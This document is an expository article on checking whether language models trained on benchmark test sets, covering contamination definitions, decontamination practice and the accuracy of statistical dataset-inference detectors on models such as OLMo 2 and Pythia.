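# Provenance-Based and Statistical Methods for Verifying That a Model Has Not Trained on an Evaluation Set

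## What it means to say that a model has not trained on a test set

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score artificial intelligence models. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish benchmark scores with each new release, and customers and other researchers use them to compare models. A score is supposed to show how well a model handles problems that were not in its training data. If the test questions were in that data, the model may reproduce memorised answers, and the score no longer shows this. Researchers call this problem contamination. To rule it out, someone can study the model's behaviour or check the records of what it trained on. Either way, they first need to define exactly what counts as contamination.

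### Splits and training stages

GSM8K is a convenient example because so many developers use it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced it as a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints one of them, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. In the worked solution, half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72.

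The GSM8K benchmark has two parts, called splits. OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 problems in the train split, which developers may use for training, and 1,319 in the test split, which they are meant to use only for scoring.

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Mid-training continues with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and a short further stage teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training then has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning,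 the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. The reference answer shapes the weights even if it never appears in any text the model reads, because the reward depends on it.

A benchmark item can enter the training data at any stage of training. From here on, "exposure" means that an item or a copy of it was in the data that updated the model's weights, and "contamination" means exposure of items that are later used to score the model.

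### What exposure does to a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how contamination affects scores by pretraining small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test split of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of clean models, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply to the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than become better at mathematics. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the thresholds may well differ for bigger ones.

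Late in training, far fewer copies of a test set are enough to raise a model's score on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a model, one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The first averaged 42.5 percent on those benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.3 percent.

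Training on a test set does not always raise a model's score on it, though. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their candidate mid-training data, but the model they trained on that data scored slightly worse on GSM8K than the one they trained on the cleaned version, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the evaluation. Evidence that a model trained on a test set is therefore not automatically evidence that its score is too high, or vice versa.

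### The four parts of an exclusion claim

The claim that a model has not trained on a test set (an exclusion claim) can be checked only if it specifies the model, the split, the training stages covered, and a matching rule for deciding whether a training text counts as a copy of a test item. Let *D* be the set of all texts used in those stages, *T* the set of items in the split, and *m*(*d*, *t*) = 1 if the rule counts text *d* as a copy of item *t*, and 0 otherwise. The claim is then that *m*(*d*, *t*) = 0 for every *d* in *D* and every *t* in *T*.

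It can be unclear which model a claim covers. Olmo 3 includes a base model and several descendants with different post-training, and the descendants may have trained on the test set even if the base model did not. Developers also average the weights of separate training runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how this was done for Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2. The 13-billion-parameter version is an average of four runs, three on a 100-billion-token data mix and one on a 300-billion-token mix, so a claim about that model has to cover both mixes.

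*Which split* the claim covers matters because not all developers evaluate on the test split. Ettinger and colleagues removed matches to every split of their benchmarks from the mid-training data, partly because they evaluate on the train splits of some benchmarks to get a larger sample.

Whether a model has trained on a test set can depend entirely on *which stages* of training are counted. When building the base model, the Olmo 3 team focused its removal of test data on the mid-training and long-document stages, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, later searched the published post-training data and found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in a reinforcement learning dataset.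 A claim about the base model would not have covered those copies, however well supported it was. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

Practice varies most in the *matching rule*. Developers usually look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 words for GPT-3, 50 characters for GPT-4, 10 tokens for Llama 2 and 8 tokens for Llama 3. Different rules can lead to different conclusions about whether the same benchmark leaked. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which pairs programming questions with code for a business-software platform, reports an audit that found none of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in the training set. But a 13-word rule flagged 22.83 percent of the items in one part of the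 benchmark (14.15 percent for the answer alone, 6.60 for the question alone and 2.08 for both). Every matching question in that part was a stock phrase of twelve words or fewer, such as "Copy an array".

### Hard cases

Whether a model has trained on a benchmark can depend on which split is meant, as OLMo 2 shows. Its developers put the GSM8K train split into mid-training, where *OLMo-Detect* (2026) also lists it, and used it again in reinforcement learning. They also added 7,924 variants of the training problems with the numbers changed. They kept the test split for evaluation (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*). It is therefore true that OLMo 2 trained on GSM8K but, on the developers' account, false that it trained on the GSM8K test split. In a short trial run, a mathematics mix that included the train split raised the score on a sample of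 200 GSM8K evaluation questions from 28.5 to 63.5. Train splits are meant for training, so this is allowed, but a reader who takes the score as a measure of general reasoning should know about it.

Test questions can also leak without their answers, which Ravaut and colleagues call input contamination, as opposed to contamination of input and label together. Training on the questions alone can still raise scores. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each unlabelled test question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded agreement with it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 12.9 to 40.2. The method does not work equally well everywhere. When *Mirage or Method?* (2025) applied it to the related Qwen2.5-7B, the model gained 21.3 points on a mathematics benchmark but 0.3 on a set of logic puzzles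 that it could barely solve to begin with. Still, a matching rule that requires question and answer together would miss the training that more than tripled the AIME score.

Paraphrases and translations of a test item can be judged as copies by origin or by content. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) goes by origin, and treats a text as the item itself, whatever its wording or language, if keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues go by content. They call a training text an exact duplicate if it contains the item verbatim, up to formatting, and a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the item. The two tests often agree, but they differ on an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found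 such a function in Olmo's training data, with different code and a different description. Many programmers have written that function without having heard of MBPP, so secrecy would not have kept it out. The function is therefore a duplicate by content but probably not by origin. The content test seems more relevant to interpreting a score, since semantic duplicates can also raise scores, but it is much harder to apply to trillions of tokens.

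Sometimes the answer was public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and the reference answer is the fix that the project's own programmers wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. The tests for another task required a parameter that the problem statement did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found signs of task-specific recall on more than 65 percent of tasks for each model they examined. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points when they disguised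 the names, layout and wording that a model might recognise. The same disguise did not lower success rates on tasks created after the models' release, which suggests that it had not simply made the tasks harder. These findings do not distinguish a model that trained on SWE-bench from one that trained on Django. Angulo and colleagues put source material in its own category for this reason. A developer who wants to exclude it has to write it into the matching rule, which for a coding model would mean giving up some of the most useful code on the internet.

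When a model trains on synthetic data, the teacher model that generated the data may itself have trained on the test set. The OLMo 2 team had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite GSM8K training problems and GPT-4o invent new ones, and outsiders cannot inspect everything those teachers trained on. If a teacher trained on the test split and writes something close to a test item, that text enters the student's training data, and the matching rule may or may not catch it. If the teacher's exposure only improves its worked solutions, no copy reaches the student, and the claim that the student did not train on the test set remains true. Ruling out this indirect benefit requires a separate claim about the teacher.

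Finally, test problems can affect a model's score without the model training on them. The OLMo 2 developers looked at results on 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems while choosing between data mixes. Those problems never updated the weights, so the exclusion claim holds. But they did influence which mix was chosen, so the score on those 200 is probably somewhat inflated. The remaining 1,119 do not have this bias. An exclusion claim also does not rule out a model looking up the answers on the web during the test, which Angulo and colleagues count as contamination too.

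### Why exclusion is harder to show than exposure

The claim that a model has not trained on a test set covers every text in every stage of its training, so a partial search cannot establish it, though a single match in the training data proves exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a random 1 percent of its pretraining data. That was enough to show that duplicates exist, but it would be weak evidence of absence. Such a sample has a 99 percent chance of missing a text that occurs once in the full corpus, and about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing one that occurs 100 times.

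A model's behaviour is also better evidence that it trained on a text than that it did not. If a model recites a long, distinctive bug fix that was not in its prompt, by far the best explanation is that it trained on that text. If it fails to recite the fix, it may never have trained on the text, it may have trained on it once and retained too little to reproduce it, or the prompt may have been wrong. Angulo and colleagues conclude that when a model's training data is undisclosed, its contamination should often be recorded as "unknown".

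### Two kinds of evidence, four levels of access

Statistical evidence comes from the model's outputs. An auditor looks for signs that the model responds differently to the test items than to comparable text it cannot have trained on. These signs are usually faint, so the auditor pools them over many items. Provenance evidence comes from records of where the training data came from, how the developer changed it, and which parts of it the training runs used.

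The tests an outsider can run depend on their access to the model. Ravaut and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the auditor gets only text answers, which allow tests of recall like OpenAI's. Gray-box access adds the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which allow finer measurements, such as whether the model gives the exact wording of a test item a higher probability than it should. White-box access gives the auditor the weights and lets them run any of these tests without limit. But the weights don't contain a readable list of training documents, so an "open-weight" model can still have a secret training set. The fourth level is access to the training data itself, which developers of "fully open" models such as Olmo 3 publish. Only this level lets an auditor search for the test items directly instead of inferring their presence from the model's behaviour.

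## How statistical detectors work and how they perform on single splits

Training raises the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of its training texts, and most statistical detectors use gray-box access to look for this effect. The most basic score is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). But it's hard to know how high the probabilities would be if the model hadn't trained on the text. Models also assign high probabilities to simple or repetitive texts that they never trained on, so researchers have invented dozens of scores that try to correct for this. Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a training text should contain few very improbable ones. The zlib ratio divides the perplexity by the text's compressed size to adjust for repetition. Other scores compare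 the text with a copy that contains typos or synonyms, or compare the model with a second model that has not trained on the text.

### Why single texts are not enough

Membership inference means using such a score to guess whether a text was in the training data. Researchers usually grade a score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text from the training data as more suspicious than a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a score that always ranks the training text higher has an AUC of 1.

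Statistical detectors have a low AUC on single texts. *OLMo-Detect* compares 18 methods on OLMo 2, using training texts and unseen texts matched for length, vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. The best methods averaged an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Curated mathematics such as GSM8K was considerably easier to detect than anything else. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two sets, the AUC changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the best methods' margin over chance.

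A detector can easily seem to work when the texts it compares happen to differ in something other than whether the model trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined a benchmark of Wikipedia articles on which Min-K% had separated training articles from unseen ones with an AUC close to 0.7. The training articles were all old and the unseen ones were all new. The researchers tested Min-K% on Pythia, a family of models whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and has official train and validation splits. On Wikipedia texts from those two splits, the AUC fell to about 0.5. They then replaced the old articles with validation texts and compared these with the new articles. The AUC went back up to 0.7 although Pythia had trained on neither set, so Min-K% had been detecting the age of the articles.

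### LLM Dataset Inference

LLM Dataset Inference, a method from Maini and colleagues, pools weak scores over many texts to test whether a whole set was in the training data. It needs a suspect set, which the model may have trained on, and a comparison set from the same distribution, which the model certainly did not train on. In the paper's example, an author who believes that a developer used their published book supplies unpublished drafts of the same chapters for comparison.

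1. The auditor splits both sets at random into a part A and a part B.
2. For every text in part A, the auditor computes 52 membership scores and fits a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for comparison texts. The regression learns which scores are useful for this kind of text. This step is necessary because no score works everywhere. Synonym substitution did well on philosophy papers, for example, and worse than chance on medical abstracts.
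3. The auditor applies the fitted regression to part B, so that each text there gets a single number. Lower numbers mean that the text looks more like the suspect set.
4. A one-sided t-test compares the two averages. The null hypothesis is μ(suspect) ≥ μ(comparison), and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. If p is below 0.1, the auditor reports that the model trained on the suspect set.

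Because the result depends on the random split, Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure ten times and combine the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). This rule is cautious, since ten runs with p = 0.01 each give a combined value of about 0.096, which only just counts as a detection.

Pooling works because an average is much less noisy than a single value. Suppose a score ranks a training text above an unseen one only 55 percent of the time, which is nearly useless for judging one text. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a t-test would typically give a p-value of about 0.1 with 100 texts on each side and below 0.0001 with 1,000 on each side.

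In the original experiments, with 1,000 texts from each split, the method detected the train split of all 20 Pile subsets that Maini and colleagues tested, sometimes with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or lower. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. There were no false positives when they compared two halves of the same validation split, which Pythia had not trained on.

But pooling magnifies every difference between the two sets, not just the difference that training makes. If the suspect texts are slightly simpler than the comparison texts, a thousand of them will show it very clearly, and the p-value will be tiny whether or not the model trained on them. The t-test being one-sided doesn't help much, because the regression can give a score a negative weight. A difference in either direction can then end up looking like membership. (Some other tests build their comparison in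 a way that guarantees the false positive rate. This one guarantees it only if the two sets really do come from the same distribution.)

This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the original method, collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger and shuffled them. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of the posts, then ran LLM Dataset Inference on two sets of posts that the model had not trained on. Because all the posts came from one author's blog and were split randomly, the conditions were close to ideal for an auditor. The method still gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

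Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to differences in topic. Each post covers a particular subject, so the two sets contained somewhat different words, and the gap tended to grow as the researchers took more passages from each post. The t-test also assumes that passages are independent draws, which 25 passages from one blog post are not, and this may have contributed to the error. A small neural classifier given only the text could hardly distinguish the two sets (AUC 0.52 to 0.59). An auditor could therefore easily check two sets for differences, find very little, and still get a false positive.

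### Post-Hoc Dataset Inference

Most dataset owners have no unpublished drafts to offer. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates the comparison set and corrects for differences between generated and real text.

The auditor cuts the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes a language model (the generator) on one part of them. The auditor then splits each remaining passage in two and uses the generator to produce a new ending from the beginning. The real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic ones become the comparison set. The audited model cannot have trained on the synthetic endings because they did not exist when it was trained.

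Of course, the two sets still differ in that one is real and the other is synthetic. To separate this difference from the effect of training, the auditor trains two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones. The first, *c*(text), sees only the text. The second, *c*(comb), also sees membership scores from the audited model. If the model never trained on the real endings, its scores should add nothing that helps to tell the two apart. The null hypothesis is therefore

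E[*c*(comb)(synthetic) − *c*(comb)(real)] ≤ E[*c*(text)(synthetic) − *c*(text)(real)],

where each classifier outputs its estimate of the probability that an ending is synthetic. If the combined classifier separates the pairs significantly better than the text-only one, the auditor concludes that the model trained on the suspect data. Zhao and colleagues also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive. Generated text tends to be simpler than human text and so to have a lower perplexity, and without the constraint the regression could turn this into a false sign of membership.

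The method depends on synthetic endings that are hard to tell from real ones. When Zhao and colleagues used paraphrases by GPT-4 instead of their own generator's endings, a text-only classifier recognised them with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 so often uses words like "remarkable" and "moreover". The membership scores could not improve on the text-only classifier, so the method returned p = 1.0 both for data the model had trained on and for data it had not. With their own generator, the text-only AUC was 0.52, and the method correctly classified the train and held-out data of all 16 Pile subsets at a threshold of 0.05.

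Zhao and colleagues write that the p-values for unseen data were all above 0.1, but four in their results are between 0.06 and 0.09, for legal opinions, GitHub code, European Parliament proceedings and Stack Exchange. An auditor who used the 0.1 threshold from the original LLM Dataset Inference would have counted all four as detections.

### CoDeC

The third method, from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, needs neither a comparison set nor a generator. It builds on the observation that language models usually predict a text better after reading a similar one. For example, a maths word problem about a school class becomes easier to predict after one about tickets to a ball game, because the two have the same structure and style. If the model has already trained on the dataset, it has little left to learn from another example,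 which may even disrupt the word sequences it has memorised.

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) turns this into a score. For each item *x* in a dataset *D*, the auditor measures the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once with *x* alone and once with another random item from *D* placed in front of it. The difference is

Δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x* after another item) − log *p*(*x* alone),

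and the contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(*x*) is negative. Zawalski and colleagues leave out the first ten tokens of each item, where the jump from one text to the next could distort the result. In their experiments, nearly all datasets that a model had trained on scored above 0.8 and nearly all unseen ones scored below 0.6. They treat scores in between as ambiguous.

On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9 percent. This AUC is calculated over whole datasets, so it is not comparable to AUCs for single texts. The task was also easier than telling a train split from a test split. The seen datasets were parts of each model's training corpus, such as arXiv papers and GitHub code, while the unseen ones came from other sources, including newer benchmarks, recent additions to Project Gutenberg and a system log from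 one of the researchers' computers.

Zawalski and colleagues state that a high CoDeC score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. When they fine-tuned a model on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, the score also became very high for MMLU questions they had left out. CoDeC measures whether a model is familiar with a kind of text. This is useful for checking whether a model has specialised in a benchmark's style, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out which split the model trained on.

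Factors other than training also affect the score. Larger models tend to score lower, and adding labels such as "Question:" lowers the score even for data the model trained on. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 percent on every dataset because it kept predicting the end of the text and a switch to its chat format.

### Results on 335 detection problems

All three methods had done well in their inventors' experiments, which mostly used large and varied training corpora. Zarzecki and colleagues tested them on benchmark-sized data, which is what someone auditing a leaderboard would have. Their 25 models were four sizes of Pythia, three sizes of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, seven medical models and eleven models from PLLuM, a Polish project. The detectors gave the right answer for 201 of 335 combinations of model, split and method, or 60 percent.

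The table lists the results by method. The last column shows how many answers would have been right, by the study's ground truth, if a detector had always returned "not trained".

| Data and models | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC | All three | Always "not trained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile subsets, Pythia | 28/32 | 12/32 | 16/32 | 56/96 | 48/96 |
| Benchmark splits, OLMo 2 | 12/18 | 13/15 | 9/18 | 34/51 | 42/51 |
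| Medical questions, medical models | 18/28 | not run | 11/28 | 29/56 | 28/56 |
| Post-training data, Polish models | 47/66 | not run | 35/66 | 82/132 | 102/132 |
| Total | 105/144 | 25/47 | 71/144 | 201/335 | 220/335 |

Together, the three detectors were right less often than a detector that always answers "not trained", which would score 66 percent because about two thirds of the cases involve data that the model had not trained on. The gap is larger on the OLMo 2 splits, where the constant answer would be right in 15 of 18 cases, compared with 12 for LLM Dataset Inference. The share of correct answers is a poor measure of how good the detectors are, because always answering "not trained" scores well without ever identifying data that the model had trained on. Their lower scores therefore don't make them worthless.

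Counting false negatives and false positives separately is more informative. LLM Dataset Inference detected 23 of the 48 cases in which the model had trained on the data, and falsely reported training in 14 of the other 96. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference detected 1 of 19 exposures. Its score of 13 correct out of 15 on OLMo 2 is high only because it almost always reported no training, which was usually correct.

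The 335 outcomes also provide less evidence than 335 independent outcomes would. On every split of the Pile, each method gave the same answer for all four sizes of Pythia, so those 96 outcomes amount to 24 results, each repeated four times.

### When train and test splits differ

For OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues used GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, often numerical, over a paragraph. According to its documentation, OLMo 2 trained on the GSM8K train split but not on the GSM8K test split or either split of MMLU or DROP. At all three model sizes, LLM Dataset Inference reported training on all three train splits and none of the test splits, which contradicted the documentation for the MMLU and DROP train splits.

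Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the train and test splits of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty, style or construction. Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness with the blog posts, and it is likely to be common. Benchmark builders have good reasons to treat a test split differently, for example by checking its answers more carefully, and no particular reason to make it statistically indistinguishable from the train split.

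The Polish models provide better evidence for this explanation than OLMo 2 does. One of the PLLuM datasets contains alignment data, which developers use late in post-training to shape a model's answers. Judging by the study's scoring, only the three chat models among the eleven had trained on its train split. LLM Dataset Inference nevertheless reported training for all eleven, with p-values that round to 0.00. For the eight models that had never trained on the data, something other than training must have made the two splits distinguishable. DROP and MMLU lack this control because all three OLMo 2 models have the same documented training history on them.

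The three correct detections on GSM8K were probably not entirely luck. *OLMo-Detect* compares GSM8K problems from the training data with held-out ones, matched so closely that a classifier using only word counts did hardly better than chance (an AUC of 0.52). GSM8K-type mathematics was still far more detectable than other data, so OLMo 2 seems to carry a real trace of the GSM8K train split. But an auditor with only the results of LLM Dataset Inference could not have distinguished the sound positive on GSM8K from the unsound one on DROP.

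### When the benchmark is too small

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was meant to remove the need for a matching comparison set, but its generator needs a lot of training text. Zarzecki and colleagues gave it 2,000 texts per Pile split, about the size of an ordinary benchmark. The GSM8K test split was too small to run the method.

With so little data, the synthetic endings were easy to spot. The text-only classifier recognised them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and adding membership scores barely changed this. On Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web, the AUC for the smallest Pythia model rose from 0.880 to 0.899 on the train split and reached the same 0.899 on the held-out split. The method gave 12 correct answers out of 32 and detected none of the train splits. On Hacker News, it missed the train split and flagged the held-out split at every model size.

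To test whether the lack of data was the cause, Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with synthetic endings released by Zhao and colleagues, which came from a generator trained on nearly the full Pile subsets. The text-only AUC dropped to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, with no false positives. The method detected Hacker News at every size and the parliamentary proceedings at every size but the smallest. It still missed the train splits of Common Crawl and Stack Exchange, which Zhao and colleagues had detected with a Pythia model of similar size.

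The amount of data may not be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues kept their passages to 64 tokens because they found their generator wrote better endings for short passages, whereas Zarzecki and colleagues generated 128-token endings. If the released endings follow the shorter limit, the second test changed both the length of the endings and the size of the generator's training set. A generator trained on a benchmark-sized dataset might do somewhat better than 12 out of 32 if it wrote shorter endings, but it would still have to learn the benchmark's style from a few thousand examples.

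The medical and Polish results point to another effect of small datasets. LLM Dataset Inference missed the train split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, for all seven medical models. It detected MedMCQA, a larger set of medical exam questions, for four of them. For the Polish models that had trained on the supervised fine-tuning data, it detected one of the twelve exposures. The evaluation sets for those data contained roughly 1,150 to 1,600 examples. Here the train and test splits may well have been similar enough, since there were no false positives on them, but the signal was too faint for that number of texts. (How faint a signal a given sample can detect is a question of statistical power, and one that an auditor can calculate in advance.)

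### When a score cannot tell splits apart

On the Pile, CoDeC correctly scored every train split above 0.8 but wrongly did the same for every test split. On Common Crawl, the train split scored 0.86 to 0.88 and the test split 0.84 to 0.86. On the parliamentary proceedings, the test split scored slightly higher than the train split. These results are expected given the fine-tuning experiment on MMLU, since a model that has trained on half of a corpus has also learned the style of the other half.

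When Zarzecki and colleagues grouped the datasets for OLMo 2 by origin, the average score was still highest for pretraining sources, lower for post-training datasets, and lowest for benchmarks used only for evaluation. But the groups overlap, so a single dataset's score is not enough to tell which group it belongs to. This is what they mean when they write that CoDeC provides only "coarse provenance signals". The score can indicate the general kind of data a model trained on, but it can't verify a claim about one split.

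In the Polish alignment data, the three chat models that had trained on the train split had CoDeC scores of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85 on it, and the eight models that had not trained on it scored between 0.25 and 0.49. CoDeC therefore separated the two groups perfectly, on the same data for which LLM Dataset Inference had flagged all eleven models. But the same three chat models scored 0.79, 0.85 and 0.84 on the test split, which they had not trained on. Comparing CoDeC scores across similar models therefore seems to be a good way to tell which models have seen data of this kind, but not whether a model trained on the test split.

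The fixed thresholds also give wrong results. The GSM8K train split scored 0.86 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 0.56 for the 7-billion one and 0.17 for the 13-billion one, although all three trained on it. Under the usual thresholds, the smallest model counts as contaminated and the other two as clean. For the two larger models, the *test* split scored higher than the train split. The two splits contain very similar problems, so it's hard to see how memorisation could produce this. A difference in formatting might explain it, given how sensitive the score is to labels.

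CoDeC's total is low partly because the study counts every score between 0.6 and 0.8 as a wrong answer. Zawalski and colleagues intended that range for cases in which the auditor should reserve judgment and compare several models.

### How faithful the tests were

In Zarzecki and colleagues' results, LLM Dataset Inference missed the Common Crawl train split of the Pile at every model size, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00. These misses account for all four of the method's errors on the Pile. They contradict the paper's statement that the method correctly distinguished train from test splits at all model sizes.

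Maini and colleagues had detected the same subset with the same family of models, so the difference may lie in the implementation. The later study's appendix describes the original 52 membership scores, but its main text describes a set-up that shares its scores with Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which uses only four: perplexity, the least probable tokens, the most probable tokens and the zlib ratio. None of these compares a text with an altered copy of itself, and Maini and colleagues had found that Common Crawl required a score of that type. If the experiments used only the four scores, the miss on Common Crawl is to be expected, and some of the misses on the medical and Polish data might have the same cause. The regression was also trained on only 250 texts per side, while the original used 1,000 examples.

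These departures matter more for the missed detections than for the false positives. Additional scores might have revealed more of the real exposures, but the train and test splits of the Polish alignment data would still have differed, and the regression would have had more ways to tell them apart. Zarzecki and colleagues acknowledge that they ran every method with default settings rather than tuning it for each task.

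### Whether the false positives were false

The results on DROP and MMLU are false positives only if OLMo 2 did not train on those datasets' train splits. That may not be true for DROP. Between 11 and 17 percent of each of OLMo 2's mid-training mixes came from FLAN, a large collection of older language datasets that researchers rewrote as instructions, and FLAN has included tasks made from DROP. If those tasks were still in the mix, LLM Dataset Inference's result on DROP would be a true positive.

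The documentation mostly settles this in the study's favour. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the developers extracted the training, validation and test items of every task in their evaluation suite, including DROP and MMLU. They then removed every FLAN document that shared 10 percent or more of its n-grams with any of those items. A DROP task normally reproduces a whole paragraph along with the question, so the filter should have caught rewritten versions easily. For Olmo 3, whose mid-training mix reuses the FLAN data, Ettinger and colleagues developed a new decontamination method, so the older filter may not have been perfect. The FLAN filter also would not have removed any copies that came in through ordinary web pages.

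Zarzecki and colleagues had to trust the developers' records to decide whether a detector was right about OLMo 2, and anyone who doubts the result has to go back to the same records. This supports the researchers' view that statistical auditing cannot yet replace transparent provenance, but it also means that their scores for the detectors are only as reliable as those records.

### The case of Gemma 3

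Zarzecki and colleagues also tried LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC on eight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not fully public. These results are not among the 335, because nobody outside the companies can say which answers are correct. Most of the model families tested positive on at least some benchmarks. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on the GSM8K train split, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower than those of the others. Zarzecki and colleagues therefore infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on that split.

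The inference has some merit. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K for all three OLMo 2 models, and curated mathematics is the easiest kind of data to detect. If Gemma 3 had trained on GSM8K as heavily as OLMo 2 did, we would expect some sign of it. A difference between the splits should also have affected both Gemma 3 and its competitors, yet only Gemma 3 was not flagged.

But the same study gives good reason for doubt. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a CoDeC score of only 0.17 on the GSM8K train split, even though it is known to have trained on that split. Its mid-training runs alone repeated the mathematics data two to four times. LLM Dataset Inference missed 25 of the study's 48 known exposures. A model that had trained on GSM8K only once, or mainly on rewritten versions of its problems, might well have produced the same results as Gemma 3.

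## When a positive statistical result is sound

For OLMo 2, only the developers' records could distinguish the correct detection on GSM8K from the apparently false one on DROP. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better membership scores will not remove this problem. They consider lawsuits in which an author must convince a judge that a company trained on the author's text, but their argument applies equally to accusations that a developer trained on a test set.

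### The argument from the false positive rate

An accusation is convincing only if an innocent model would rarely produce the same evidence. Let *x* be the text in question, *f* the model, *T*(*f*, *x*) the auditor's score, and *S* the range of scores that counts as a detection. The false positive rate is then

FPR = Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S*], for models *f* trained on the same data without *x*.

Here the text is fixed, and the probability is over training runs. To estimate it, the auditor would have to retrain the model many times without *x*. Researchers can do this with a small model whose training set they assembled themselves. An outsider can't do it with a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford the runs.

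Auditors therefore usually keep the model fixed and count how often the score flags other texts that the model cannot have trained on. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which this method badly underestimates the false positive rate. Suppose models not trained on *x* have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by chance in the training run, and a loss of 1 otherwise. On every other unseen text, their loss is always 1. An auditor who flags any loss below 0.5 will accuse an innocent developer half the time, but will measure a false positive rate of zero on the other texts.

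Using more similar comparison texts has limited benefit. An auditor can compare articles published just before a model's cutoff date with those published just after it, since the two groups are much alike. But a developer who collected a newspaper's site a year before the cutoff has none of the articles published just before it, and may have thousands of older ones that this comparison can't test. Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggested as comparison texts, are also imperfect because they tend to be less polished than what the author published.

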